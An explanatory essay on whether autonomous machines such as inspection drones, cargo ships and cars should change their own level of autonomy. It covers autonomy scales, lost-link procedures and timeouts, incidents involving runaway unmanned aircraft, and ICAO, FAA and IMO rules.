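# Should an autonomous system be allowed to change its own level of autonomy?

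## What does it mean for a machine to change its own level of autonomy?

A machine's level of autonomy is how much of a task it decides and does without a person's approval. Engineers traditionally set that level permanently at the design stage. Inagaki (2004), in *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines*, lists three ways they did this: give each function to whichever of person and machine performs it better, automate everything that technology can automate, or choose the cheapest split. In many systems, the division of work now changes during operation. A pilot may fly the whole take-off by hand, then pass the vertical flight path to the computer once the aircraft is climbing and keep only the horizontal path. Designers of such a system have to settle when each task passes between person and machine, and whether a person or, as in some systems, the machine makes that decision.

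For example, an operator might use a small unmanned aircraft to inspect a power line. The operator sits in a van several kilometres away, out of sight of the aircraft, and sends it commands by radio while receiving video and status data. If the aircraft flies behind a ridge and the signal fades, they lose contact, which engineers call lost link. The aircraft's battery would eventually run out if it hovered there, so its designers have given it a timer. After, say, thirty seconds without a signal, the software makes the aircraft abandon the inspection, climb to a preset height and fly home.

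That change was machine-initiated because no person commanded it when it happened. The thirty seconds of silence were its trigger, the measured condition that starts a change. "Operator steers" and "return home" are two of the aircraft's operating modes. Each mode has a name, a fixed level of autonomy and a list of permitted actions. The authorised range is the set of modes that people have approved in advance and the approved changes between them.

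### The ten-level scale

The usual numerical scale for levels of autonomy goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers might share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The table below paraphrases the scale, with one later addition, and applies it to the inspection aircraft when its signal is weak but still working.

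| Level | What the computer does | The aircraft, as its signal weakens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | The operator notices and turns it back |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows hold, climb, return, land |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | The screen shows climb and return |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends return |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It returns once the operator presses "yes" |
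| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It returns in ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 6.5 | Announces the action, then acts | It displays "returning" and turns at once |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It turns, then displays a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | It turns; the operator has to ask why |
| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to report | It turns, perhaps without a notice |
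| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person | It turns and disregards any command |

The important step is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the machine doesn't act until a person agrees. At level 6 it acts unless someone stops it, and from level 6.5 it acts without waiting.

Level 6.5 was added to the scale after Inagaki's group found in 1998 that it lacked a level between 6 and 7 that mattered in theory and in practice, as Inagaki (2018) recounts in *自動化レベル* ("levels of automation"). His earlier paper illustrates the need for this level with a car whose sensors detect that the vehicle ahead is braking hard. The car could warn the driver to brake (level 4), or warn and then brake if the driver is slow to respond (level 6), but both assume there is time to spare. If there isn't, the car could brake first and report afterwards (level 7), but then the driver feels the car do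 something unexplained, which human-factors researchers call an automation surprise. At level 6.5, the car announces that it is braking as it brakes, which explains the braking without delaying it, though the driver has no say.

So the scale is useful. It also compresses several different things into one number, and at least three of them matter here.

Inagaki divides work into sensing, analysis, decision and action, and a machine can automate each stage to a different degree. The collision-avoidance system on airliners senses the other aircraft, works out the threat and selects a climb or a descent by itself. The pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre, so Inagaki puts the system at level 4, a number that shows little of how much the computer has already done.

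A machine's level of autonomy also depends on how closely a person has to watch it. *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) describes three driving states in which the computer handles both steering and speed. The driver must monitor constantly in one, some of the time in another and never in the third.

The scale also assumes that the person and the machine can communicate. Levels 5 to 9 differ only in what the two communicate: an approval, a veto, a notice, or an answer to a query. Most of those differences disappear when the link fails. An aircraft set to level 5 would wait for an approval that cannot arrive. An aircraft set to level 6 would wait out a veto period in which nobody can veto, then act as it would at level 7, except that its report would reach no one. In addition to choosing a level, the designers of the inspection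 aircraft therefore have to specify what it does when the link fails.

### Independence and authority

People often describe the aircraft as "more autonomous" after it loses its link, and in one sense it is. Its independence, meaning how far it acts without a person watching or approving, has increased because the trained operator who was looking through its camera can no longer watch or stop it.

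The aircraft's authority, the set of actions it may take, can shrink at the same moment its independence grows. With the operator at the controls, it could fly within a few metres of live conductors, circle a pylon, or leave the planned route to look at a damaged insulator. On its own, it may climb to one height, follow one path and land at one spot. A sensible designer may well want the machine to have less authority when fewer people are watching it.

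The aircraft's authority can also grow while supervision stays as close as before. For example, if the link is fine, the operator might still watch every frame but let the aircraft plan its own route around each pylon.

*Test Agents* (Enoiu and Frasheri, 2016), a proposal for software tests that organise themselves, draws a related distinction between two dimensions of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is the ability to complete a task without outside help, and the ability to decide one's own goals. The aircraft on its way home needs to be quite self-sufficient, because it has to navigate, manage its battery and land without assistance. But it has no say over its goal, which people chose before take-off. An engineer who improves its navigation makes it more self-sufficient without giving it any new permission.

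Permission to do something is also separate from permission to change who does it. The aircraft might have full authority to fly home but no authority to start doing so by itself, so it could only propose the change and wait. Or it might be free to make the change itself but allowed to do very little afterwards. Whether a machine should control its own level of autonomy is a question about permission to make the change, but an answer also has to say what the machine may do once it has switched.

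### Who starts the change, and who ends up in control

Lu and de Winter sort changes of control into four types, based on who initiates the change and who is in control afterward. They wrote about cars, but the types apply fairly easily to other machines.

| Started by | In control afterwards | In a car | In the inspection flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The driver notices a fault and takes the wheel | The operator takes over for a closer look at an insulator |
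| Person | Machine | The driver switches the automation on | The operator presses "return home" |
| Machine | Person | The car meets a situation it cannot handle and warns the driver to take over | The aircraft loses track of the line and asks the operator to steer |
| Machine | Machine | The driver has a heart attack and the car takes over | The link fails and the aircraft flies home |

Changing a setting within a mode doesn't change the level of autonomy. For example, cruise control still controls a car's speed after the driver raises the target, and moving a waypoint doesn't change how much of the flying an aircraft does itself.

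Lu and de Winter call a change active if the party that starts it also ends up in control, since that party is usually prepared. They call it passive if the other party ends up in control. They worry most about a machine handing control to a person, because a driver who cannot respond properly may crash. Before such a handover, the machine issues a takeover request, a warning that the person must resume control within a set time.

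Lost link fits this scheme awkwardly. Formally it is an active change, because the aircraft starts it and ends up in control. But the timer measures only how long the link has been silent, not whether the aircraft has enough battery to get home or whether its satellite positioning works behind that ridge. Losing contact with the operator triggers the change, and the aircraft may be no more ready to take control than a drowsy driver. Something else has to ensure that it is ready, such as checks before take-off or a second condition on the switch.

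The car and the inspection aircraft also differ on consent. Lu and de Winter recommend that automation should not act without human consent except where a person would otherwise come to harm, as with the heart attack. A car that takes over from a driver may be overriding someone whose hands are on the wheel. The aircraft overrides nobody, because its operator has already lost the ability to command it. If people consented, they did so before the flight, when they approved the lost-link procedure.

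*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) distinguishes systems in which only the operator may switch levels of autonomy from those in which both the operator and the robot may. In a third type, machine-initiated systems, only the machine may switch. The robot in the study, built with disaster response in mind, has two levels. The operator either drives it with a joypad or clicks a point on a map and lets it navigate there itself. In the human-initiated version only the operator can switch between the two, while in the mixed-initiative version a piece of software called a control switcher can too. The control switcher is separate from the navigation software. "The machine changes its own level" nearly always means something like this, with one component reassigning control of the rest.

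Chiou and colleagues also limit what counts as a machine changing its own level of autonomy. If the software only suggests a change and the operator makes it, the system is still human-initiated. If a robot under manual control blocks a command that would drive it into a wall, it has intervened within that level without changing it. By these definitions, the inspection aircraft is mixed-initiative while the link holds, since the operator can press "return home" and the software can also trigger a return. Once the link is lost, only the software can change the level.

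Researchers use inconsistent terms for these arrangements. In *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2024) reserve "adjustable autonomy" for systems that only humans can switch and "sliding autonomy" for systems that the machine switches. Enoiu and Frasheri use "adaptive autonomy" for agents that change their own levels, and list "adjustable" and "sliding" autonomy as similar notions. Inagaki's "adaptive automation" is broader and includes both designs in which the computer reassigns a task immediately and designs in which it proposes the reassignment and waits for approval. A reader who meets one of these terms in a paper therefore needs to check who is allowed to make the change.

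### Three things a machine might do

"Changing its own level of autonomy" can still describe three quite different behaviours.

The machine may follow a switching rule that people fixed in advance, such as the thirty-second timer, so that it triggers a change people have already decided on. Inagaki calls this kind of rule critical-event logic. Designers define an event, such as a danger that leaves a person too little time to respond, and the system reassigns the task when it detects that event. His examples include a system on some military aircraft that steers the aircraft away when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

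Alternatively, the machine may use its own judgement to choose among approved modes. If an inspection aircraft lost its link, for example, it might be permitted to wait, climb to regain the signal, fly home or land at once. It would choose after estimating its battery, the wind and the odds of the signal coming back. The switcher that Chiou and colleagues built does something similar on a small scale, using a running measure of performance to infer whether the robot would do better at its other level of autonomy.

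The boundary between these two is blurry, because any program is in some sense a rule fixed in advance. A workable test is whether an engineer could write a table beforehand, which a person could check, showing which mode follows from each condition. The table for the timer has one row. Nobody could write the table for a switcher that weighs many noisy estimates, so an assessor has to examine the quality of its choices instead.

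In the earlier cases the machine stayed within limits people had set, but it may also change those limits by altering the rule or the authorised range. If the aircraft records a dozen brief dropouts behind the same ridge and lengthens its own timer from thirty seconds to five minutes, it has rewritten the rule. If it then gives itself a new mode that nobody approved, "finish the inspection without a link", it has widened the authorised range. People disagree about whether a machine should ever be allowed to widen its own range.

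A design can shift from one of these to another without anyone quite intending it. Inagaki describes a lane-keeping system that monitors the driver's steering and, when the small corrections stop, withdraws its help so that the driver has to steer. He notes that designers must tune such switching to the individual, since a workload that is comfortable for one person is too much or too little for another. If an engineer does the tuning, the switching rule stays under human control, but if the car does it while operating, the car is changing its own rule, perhaps without anyone thinking of it that way.

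All three differ from learning new behaviour. An aircraft that gets better at spotting cracked insulators over a season does its task better, but who decides and what the aircraft may do stay the same. Enoiu and Frasheri separate the two in their design, where agents adapt their autonomy from the start and engineers could add learning later. The two are no longer separate if what the system learns also affects the trigger for changing its autonomy. An aircraft that learns to predict signal loss, and changes its autonomy based on that prediction, will switch at different moments next year than it does today, even though no one has edited the rule.

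These differences affect what engineers would have to prove before the aircraft flies. Safety engineers present this proof as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the inspection aircraft, the top claim might be that losing the link anywhere along this line leads to a safe state, one whose risk is acceptable for the current mode and surroundings. Narrower claims would support it (the timer starts when it should, the route home clears the pylons, the battery reserve is large enough), each with its own tests or calculations. If the aircraft follows a fixed rule, the engineers can check each possible switch. If it chooses among modes, they must also show that it chooses well enough across conditions they could not list. If it can rewrite its own timer, evidence gathered for a thirty-second setting does not automatically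 cover a five-minute one, so they would need either a proven limit on what it can change or a new argument for each change.

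## What do machines do when the communications link is lost?

When the inspection aircraft loses its signal behind the ridge, the operator can no longer approve or veto anything. The aircraft has to carry on along the power line, hover, land where it is or fly home without a person's say. Leaving out a lost-link procedure doesn't avoid the choice, because the aircraft might then keep following the last command it received, which could mean flying at five metres a second towards whatever is in front of it.

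Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, treats an unmanned aircraft as autonomous if it does not allow a pilot to intervene in managing the flight, according to *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025), an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. By that definition, any remotely piloted aircraft is autonomous while its link is down.

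The best response varies with the machine. A small multirotor can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so it circles. A ship that stops its engines drifts, perhaps into a shipping lane, and a car that stops in its lane blocks the traffic behind it. Designers of a weapon must also decide whether it may still attack when nobody can call it off.

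### From the first missed signal to reconnection

Silence indicates a lost link only if a signal was due. The ground station therefore sends a short message at a fixed interval, say once a second, even when the operator isn't touching the controls. Each message, called a heartbeat, resets a counter on the aircraft. The aircraft sends status messages back, and the ground station counts those in the same way.

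The thirty-second timer described earlier would normally sit in the middle of a longer procedure. Here is a plausible one for the inspection aircraft:

| Time since the last signal | What the aircraft does | What happens at the ground station |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 seconds | Carries on and counts the misses | Nothing visible |
| 3 seconds | Stops and hovers | An alert sounds |
| 30 seconds | Abandons the inspection and climbs to a preset height | The screen shows "lost link" and the route the aircraft should now follow |
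| About 1 minute | Hovers at that height and listens for a signal | The operator tries another antenna and warns anyone who needs to know |
| About 2 minutes | Flies home along a stored route | The operator clears the landing spot |
| On arrival | Lands | The operator confirms that it is down |

The early steps cause little disruption and are easy to undo. If the signal returns after five seconds, hovering has only briefly delayed the operator, whereas flying home would have ended the inspection. The aircraft climbs before it returns because this kind of radio works best with a clear line of sight, and a little height may be enough to restore one over the ridge.

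The pause at the top needs a battery limit as well as a time limit. If the flight home needs four minutes of battery plus a reserve, the aircraft has to leave while it still has that much, however long it has waited for the link. A careful designer would make the aircraft return when it reaches either limit.

A link can also fail in only one direction, so that one end detects the loss and the other may not. If only the uplink fails, the operator still receives live video from an aircraft that no longer responds to the controls. If only the downlink fails, the operator sees a frozen picture, but the aircraft still receives every heartbeat and so does not start its lost-link procedure. One remedy is for the ground station to stop sending heartbeats whenever it stops receiving data from the aircraft, so that the aircraft's timer detects the failure too.

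The aircraft also needs a rule for reconnecting. The signal might return for two seconds as the aircraft clears the ridge. If the first heartbeat restored its old mode, the aircraft would descend to resume the inspection, lose the signal again and repeat the cycle until its battery ran low. Under a better rule, the aircraft would wait for, say, ten unbroken seconds of signal before offering control to the operator, and would continue home until the operator accepted. The delay would also give the operator time to find out where the aircraft is and what it is doing. Lu and de Winter's worry about cars that hand control to an unprepared driver applies equally to an operator who has been looking at a blank screen for two minutes.

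### How long should the machine wait?

A longer timeout makes the aircraft less likely to abandon work over a trivial interruption, but it also leaves the aircraft flying unsupervised for longer when the link is actually lost. This trade-off is simple to calculate if each signal has the same chance of being lost, regardless of whether the previous one was.

Suppose the ground station sends one signal a second and 10% go missing. The chance that any three particular signals all go missing is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Each run of misses is counted once, starting just after a signal that got through, and 90% of signals get through. An aircraft that acts after three misses in a row therefore produces 3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1³, or about 3.2, false alarms an hour. Waiting for six misses reduces this to 3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1⁶, or about 0.003 an hour, which is one in roughly 300 hours of flying. It also adds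 three seconds of delay, in which an aircraft moving at five metres a second covers 15 metres.

This trade-off looks too good to be true. Each further second of waiting would cut the false alarms by another factor of ten, so a thirty-second timer would give about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ an hour. An aircraft that had been flying since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have had one. If this reasoning held, nobody would bother to wait longer than about ten seconds.

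Designers wait longer because real losses come in bursts. Whatever blocked one signal is usually still there a second later. The ridge is still in the way, another transmitter on the same frequency may keep sending for a minute, and a turning aircraft's body can block the path between the two antennas until the aircraft levels out.

A simple model shows how much this matters. The average loss is still 10%, but the link alternates between good stretches, which average 90 seconds and lose no signals, and gaps, which average 10 seconds and lose every signal. Each second, a gap has a 90% chance of continuing. The link has 36 gaps an hour on average, and the chance that a gap loses at least *k* signals in a row is 0.9 to the power *k* − 1.

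| Misses before the aircraft acts | False alarms an hour, independent losses | False alarms an hour, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 29 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 21 |
| 30 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.7 |
| 60 | effectively none | 0.07 |

Waiting for six misses instead of three now cuts false alarms by about a quarter, compared with a thousandfold before. Even with a one-minute wait, a false alarm still occurs about every 14 hours.

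This is a good reason to split the response into stages. With these numbers, an aircraft that hovered after three misses and left after thirty would pause 29 times an hour, which is irritating, and abandon the job 1.7 times an hour, which would make it nearly useless in that valley. The operator could lengthen the second timer without changing the first. A relay antenna on the ridge would be better still, since it would shorten the gaps and make both pauses and departures less frequent.

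The burst model is still too optimistic because it places the gaps at random, while a ridge blocks the signal at the same place on every flight. Engineers need a record of how long the gaps last along the actual route, in the actual weather. An average loss rate measured over an open field is little help in estimating how long those gaps will last.

The right delay also depends on what is nearby. A ship at 15 knots covers about 230 metres in thirty seconds. That distance hardly matters in mid-ocean, but in a harbour approach it may be most of the room the ship has. So a single timeout for a whole voyage or flight will be too long in some places and too short in others.

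A probe in deep space often receives nothing for days, because missions share the large antennas on Earth and because planets or the Sun can block the signal. Engineers therefore set its command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives, to run for days or even weeks. If the timer runs out, something on board has probably broken. The software then starts a planned sequence, which might turn an antenna towards Earth, switch to a spare receiver and shut down everything that isn't needed to keep the probe warm and powered.

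Unlike the aircraft, the probe cannot go home and has nothing nearby to hit, so it changes mode mainly to get the link back. Like the aircraft's timer, its command-loss timer does not detect the cause of the silence. The timer runs down in the same way whether the receiver has failed or the controllers have had nothing to send, so controllers need to send an occasional command just to restart it.

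### Flights that did not follow the plan

A well-chosen timeout doesn't help if the aircraft then does the wrong thing. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, from its air station at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes into the flight, the operators lost their link to it, according to a Navy statement reported in sUAS News' *Fire Scout on sight seeing trip* (2010).

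The helicopter had a program "that's supposed to have it immediately return to the airfield" if it lost its link, according to a Navy commander quoted in the New York Times and again in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, it flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was still about 40 miles from the city.

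The operators took about half an hour to regain control of the helicopter. They moved to a second ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land at Webster Field, according to The Register's *'Software error' sends droid off military reservation* (2010). IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course* reports that fighters were nearly sent to intercept it.

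The accounts differ on what the software did wrong. IEEE Spectrum attributes the original loss of control to a software problem, while the Navy statement in FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* concerns an anomaly that let the aircraft depart from its programmed behaviour afterwards. The Register also mentions an unfortunate action by a user. The second station could still reach the helicopter, so its radio had not failed permanently. The serious failure was in the lost-link procedure, which has to work when nobody can correct it.

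At the end of January 2017, US Army soldiers launched an RQ-7 Shadow, a small fixed-wing reconnaissance aircraft, from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona and lost contact with it. A Shadow that loses contact is supposed to fly to a point its crew has set in advance and circle there while they try to reconnect, but this one didn't. The soldiers assumed it had come down nearby and searched for it. About ten days later, a hiker found it in a tree outside Denver, Colorado, roughly 1,000 kilometres away.

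To get that far, the Shadow must have stayed in the air for hours with a working engine and enough control to keep itself level. Either the return never began or it failed partway through, and the Army didn't tell the press at the time which had happened. In one respect this was worse than the Fire Scout flight, because the Navy at least knew where its helicopter was.

Sometimes an aircraft starts its lost-link procedure as designed but can no longer carry it out. SKYbrary describes how US Customs and Border Protection lost a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft, near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006. While moving control from one console to another, the pilot skipped the checklist and accidentally shut off the fuel, which stopped the engine. To save its battery, the aircraft then switched off several systems, including the satellite link and the transponder, which identifies the aircraft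 and its altitude to air traffic control.

So the aircraft was following a rule when it cut off its own operator. The pilot expected it to fly its stored lost-link route until the link came back or it reached the departure airport. But the route did not include a return there, and the aircraft had no engine power anyway. It crashed within 100 yards of a house.

Nobody else could have predicted its path either. The stored route differed from the one approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The pilot had not told air traffic controllers about the change, and they had not asked. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended wiring transponders to the emergency or battery supply, so that an aircraft that lost power would at least remain visible to controllers and other aircraft.

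The Predator case shows that the route stored on board must match the one other people have been given, because they have to plan around an aircraft that nobody is controlling. The timeout arithmetic leaves out this requirement, which is also a reason to keep lost-link procedures simple. An aircraft that calculated its route from the wind, its battery and the odds of reconnecting might choose a better way home, but a controller would find that route harder to anticipate.

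### Rules for aircraft

ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft has been writing international standards since 2011, and as of October 2026 the main ones are about to start applying. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which covers the control link between pilot and aircraft, becomes applicable on 26 November 2026. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's national version, *SD-ATELCOM Vol VI* (2025), gives the same month. Freight News reports that ICAO's standards for certifying the aircraft and the stations pilots fly them from also become applicable that month.

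The standards on how operators must run international flights may be postponed. ICAO adopted them in 2024 as Part IV of Annex 6, and Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that they would also apply from 26 November 2026. The Council of the European Union's briefing for European governments, *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026), later listed a postponement among the decisions due at ICAO's council meeting in March and April. Diotalevi (2026) reports in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that ICAO's technical commission recommended November 2030 as the new date, which he still described as a proposal in late April. If that date is adopted, the standards for the link will apply four years before the standards for operating the aircraft that depend on it.

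Diotalevi, who represents the international federation of air traffic controllers on the ICAO panel, reports two changes that deal directly with lost link. Both concern interception, when a military aircraft flies up to a stray one to identify it or turn it around. Existing rules rely heavily on visual signals between two pilots, which don't work if one aircraft has no pilot on board. The panel has added a standard radio phrase, "LOST C2 LINK" (C2 stands for command and control), for use when the people involved share no common language.

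The panel also wants interceptor pilots to know that the unmanned aircraft's collision-avoidance system stays on during lost link, so the aircraft may swerve away from anything that flies close to it, including the interceptor. If fighters had gone up to intercept a Fire Scout with such a system, it might have dodged them. Such an aircraft keeps permission to leave its stored route to avoid a collision, even though it may have lost permission to do most other things.

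It is unclear how far ICAO has shown all this to be safe. Diotalevi led a "stress test" of the new standards, but by his account it was a tabletop exercise that, at the ICAO secretariat's request, looked for gaps and unclear wording and did not question whether the provisions were safe. ICAO also has yet to settle the figures for how well a control link must perform in each kind of airspace. Diotalevi thinks the link's delay may force controllers to keep these aircraft further from other traffic, particularly near airports. He would count that as a major defeat, since the panel had always assumed that controllers wouldn't need to treat these aircraft differently. He writes as a controllers' representative who has warned about this since 2018, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the panel itself asked him to lead the exercise.

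US rules have so far dealt with lost links mostly by keeping the operator close to the aircraft. Part 107, the FAA's rule for commercial drones of up to 55 pounds, bars flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) unless the operator has a waiver or exemption, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). The power-line operator in the van, several kilometres from the aircraft, would need one.

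The FAA plans to add a separate rule, Part 108, that would make flights beyond visual line of sight routine. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, operators would need FAA approval for the areas where they fly, and would have to assess hazards before each flight and ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for lost-link situations. Much of the effort would therefore go into preventing a lost link, or at least knowing beforehand where one is likely.

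The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and later reopened it for comment until 11 February 2026, focusing on right of way and on detecting and avoiding other aircraft (Crowell & Moring, *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*, 2026). It sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. The rule's contents were not yet public a few days later (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026), so the final lost-link requirements may differ from the proposed ones.

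### Rules for ships

The most detailed account of what a machine should do on its own is the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

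The code builds on what IMO calls an operational envelope, a written description of what the ship can do safely and in what conditions, including radio coverage. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state, such as holding position or anchoring. Designers should assess the risk of each fallback state and write testable requirements for how the ship enters and recovers from it. Depending on the risk, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. If it cannot stay within any of them, contingency plans apply.

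Losing the link doesn't automatically put a ship outside its envelope. Under the code, a ship is in what IMO calls a degraded state when one system stops working as intended but the ship as a whole can still operate safely. A ship whose approved envelope allows it to navigate a stretch of open sea by itself could presumably continue without the link. But if the envelope for a harbour approach depends on a remote operator, losing the link there should send the ship into fallback. The code leaves the criteria for changing modes to each ship's own operating document, so it doesn't impose a single timeout on all ships and waters.

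IMO is stricter when it suspects an attack. A ship that loses communication after a security incident should enter a fallback state and stay there until it has secure communications again. If intruders have compromised the control centre on shore, there should be a way to cut the link deliberately, and the ship should then go into fallback or accept control from somewhere else. It should reconnect to that centre only after someone has verified that the centre is secure. Ten seconds of clean signal would be enough for the inspection aircraft behind its ridge, but a hijacked control centre can send a perfectly clean signal. (Silence can be an attack too, since anyone with a jammer can start a lost-link procedure.)

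The code also provides for alerts when a ship needs to enter fallback, when it enters fallback, and when it tries to and fails. A ship with no link cannot send these alerts to the shore, so the control centre has to detect the loss of contact itself. This is presumably why IMO lists communication failures at the centre as a separate alert.

IMO wants the crew or remote operators responsible for a ship to be "always" able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions. It also wants the ship to have a human master, who may be on shore, with the means to intervene when necessary. A ship with nobody on board cannot meet that standard while its link is down. Until contact returns, the master remains responsible for the ship but can influence it only through the instructions that people approved before it sailed.

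## Why let the machine decide at all?

A ship that has lost its link acts alone because nobody can reach it. Taking over from someone who is at the controls is harder to justify, and the usual view in aviation has been that a machine shouldn't do it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, give the principle as "the human must have final authority over the automation". It is part of human-centred automation, an approach they associate with Charles Billings and his 1997 book on aviation. On the ten-level scale that Sheridan co-wrote, the principle permits levels 1 to 5 and rules out level 6 upwards, where the machine acts unless someone stops it.

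### The case for human final authority

One reason for the principle is that if a driver or pilot will take the blame for a crash, it seems unfair to let a machine take away the means of preventing it. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, as it stood when Inagaki and Sheridan wrote, required drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Amy Pritchett, an aerospace professor quoted in the magazine Aerospace America, argues that a person who hands work to automation "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome".

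People may also know things that the designers didn't. Inagaki (2005) writes in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that designers cannot foresee every event in a system's working life, so operators have to finish the design on the spot. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, gives the example of the DC-9 airliner, whose wind-shear warning stayed off for seven seconds while the flaps moved. On 2 July 1994, a DC-9 met severe wind shear at 275 feet near Charlotte airport while its flaps were moving, and crashed. The pilots had full authority, but that did not prevent the crash. However, a machine with the power to overrule pilots would follow the same kind of rules as the warning system, written by people who could not foresee every flight.

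Another reason is that people can be taken by surprise. During a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, an Airbus A330 was climbing towards 2,000 feet on autopilot when the crew cut one engine to idle to simulate a failure. At the same moment the autopilot changed to the mode that levels the aircraft off, and the pilots didn't notice. The autopilot had calculated the climb with both engines running, at 6,000 feet per minute. On one engine the aircraft could climb at only 2,000, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to make up the difference. Inagaki reports that when the captain disconnected the autopilot, the nose had reached 31.6 degrees and he could no longer recover.

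### When the person cannot act in time

Final authority protects people only if they can use it. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a driver may fail to notice a hazard, misjudge it, or fail to predict what will happen next. Even a driver who understands the situation may not have time to respond. They also challenge the argument from responsibility. If no human could have responded in the time available, it makes little sense to blame the driver just because the designers gave the driver all the authority.

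Inagaki's example is a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had deployed the speed brakes, panels that add drag, to descend faster, then lost track of their position and flew toward mountains in the dark. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied full thrust but left the speed brakes extended.

Inagaki argues that the aircraft would have cleared the mountain if a computer had retracted the speed brakes. Pilots almost never want full thrust and speed brakes together, so the computer would have been completing what the pilot was trying to do. He would let a computer take such life-saving actions without a command at the time, provided the operator had approved them beforehand. The operator of the inspection aircraft gives the same kind of consent to its lost-link procedure.

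Cali is an easy case because the pilot's intention was obvious. Inagaki and Sheridan's probability model deals with a computer that may be wrong. In their first example, a car follows another that may brake hard. The computer assesses whether the traffic is unsafe and, only if it detects danger, checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes.

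In simpler notation than theirs, the model needs five probabilities:

- *d*: the computer recognises a real danger
- *f*: it reports danger when the road is safe
- *n*: it correctly detects that the driver isn't braking
- *e*: it misses braking that the driver has already started
- *r*: the driver responds properly to a warning

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors about the traffic and errors about the driver are independent, which lets them multiply the probabilities. They also assume that the warning and the brakes work whenever the computer triggers them.

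| True situation | Result | With a warning | With automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, driver not braking | The car avoids a crash | *d* × *n* × *r* | *d* × *n* |
| Danger, driver already braking | The computer intervenes unnecessarily | *d* × *e* | *d* × *e* |
| No danger, driver not braking | The computer intervenes wrongly | *f* × *n* | *f* × *n* |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *d* is 0.95, *n* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.7. A warning then prevents about 66% of the crashes that an inattentive driver would otherwise have, and automatic braking prevents about 94%. The two designs intervene by mistake equally often, but a false warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system, while false braking may cause a rear-end collision.

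In this model, automatic braking always prevents crashes at least as well as a warning, because the two formulas differ only by the factor *r*, which cannot exceed one. This result follows almost entirely from the assumption that the brakes work. The model is more informative about timing. A computer can make fewer false judgements if it waits for more data, but waiting leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning. Automatic braking can start later because it doesn't depend on the driver's response.

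### Stopping a driver from doing something

Their second example is a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer infers the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and checks the next lane. It can then warn the driver or resist the manoeuvre. "Hard protection" ignores the driver's steering for a while. "Soft protection" stiffens the wheel, but the driver can push through it.

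Hard protection prevents the most crashes in the model, again because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. It is also the worst option when the computer is wrong, because it stops the driver from making a safe lane change. The computer is more likely to be wrong here than in the first example because it has to infer what the driver intends, whereas a car can easily detect whether someone is pressing the brake.

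Inagaki and two colleagues had already tested both situations in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no errors. Automatic action prevented crashes that warnings did not, because some drivers ignored the warnings. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it was always right. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest soft protection as a compromise because it lets the driver take authority back.

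That compromise depends on an override that people can use under stress. In 1994 an Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya when the pilot accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He knew which mode the autopilot was in, but he tried to force the nose down instead of following the procedure for cancelling that mode. The autopilot countered his push as it would a disturbance, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

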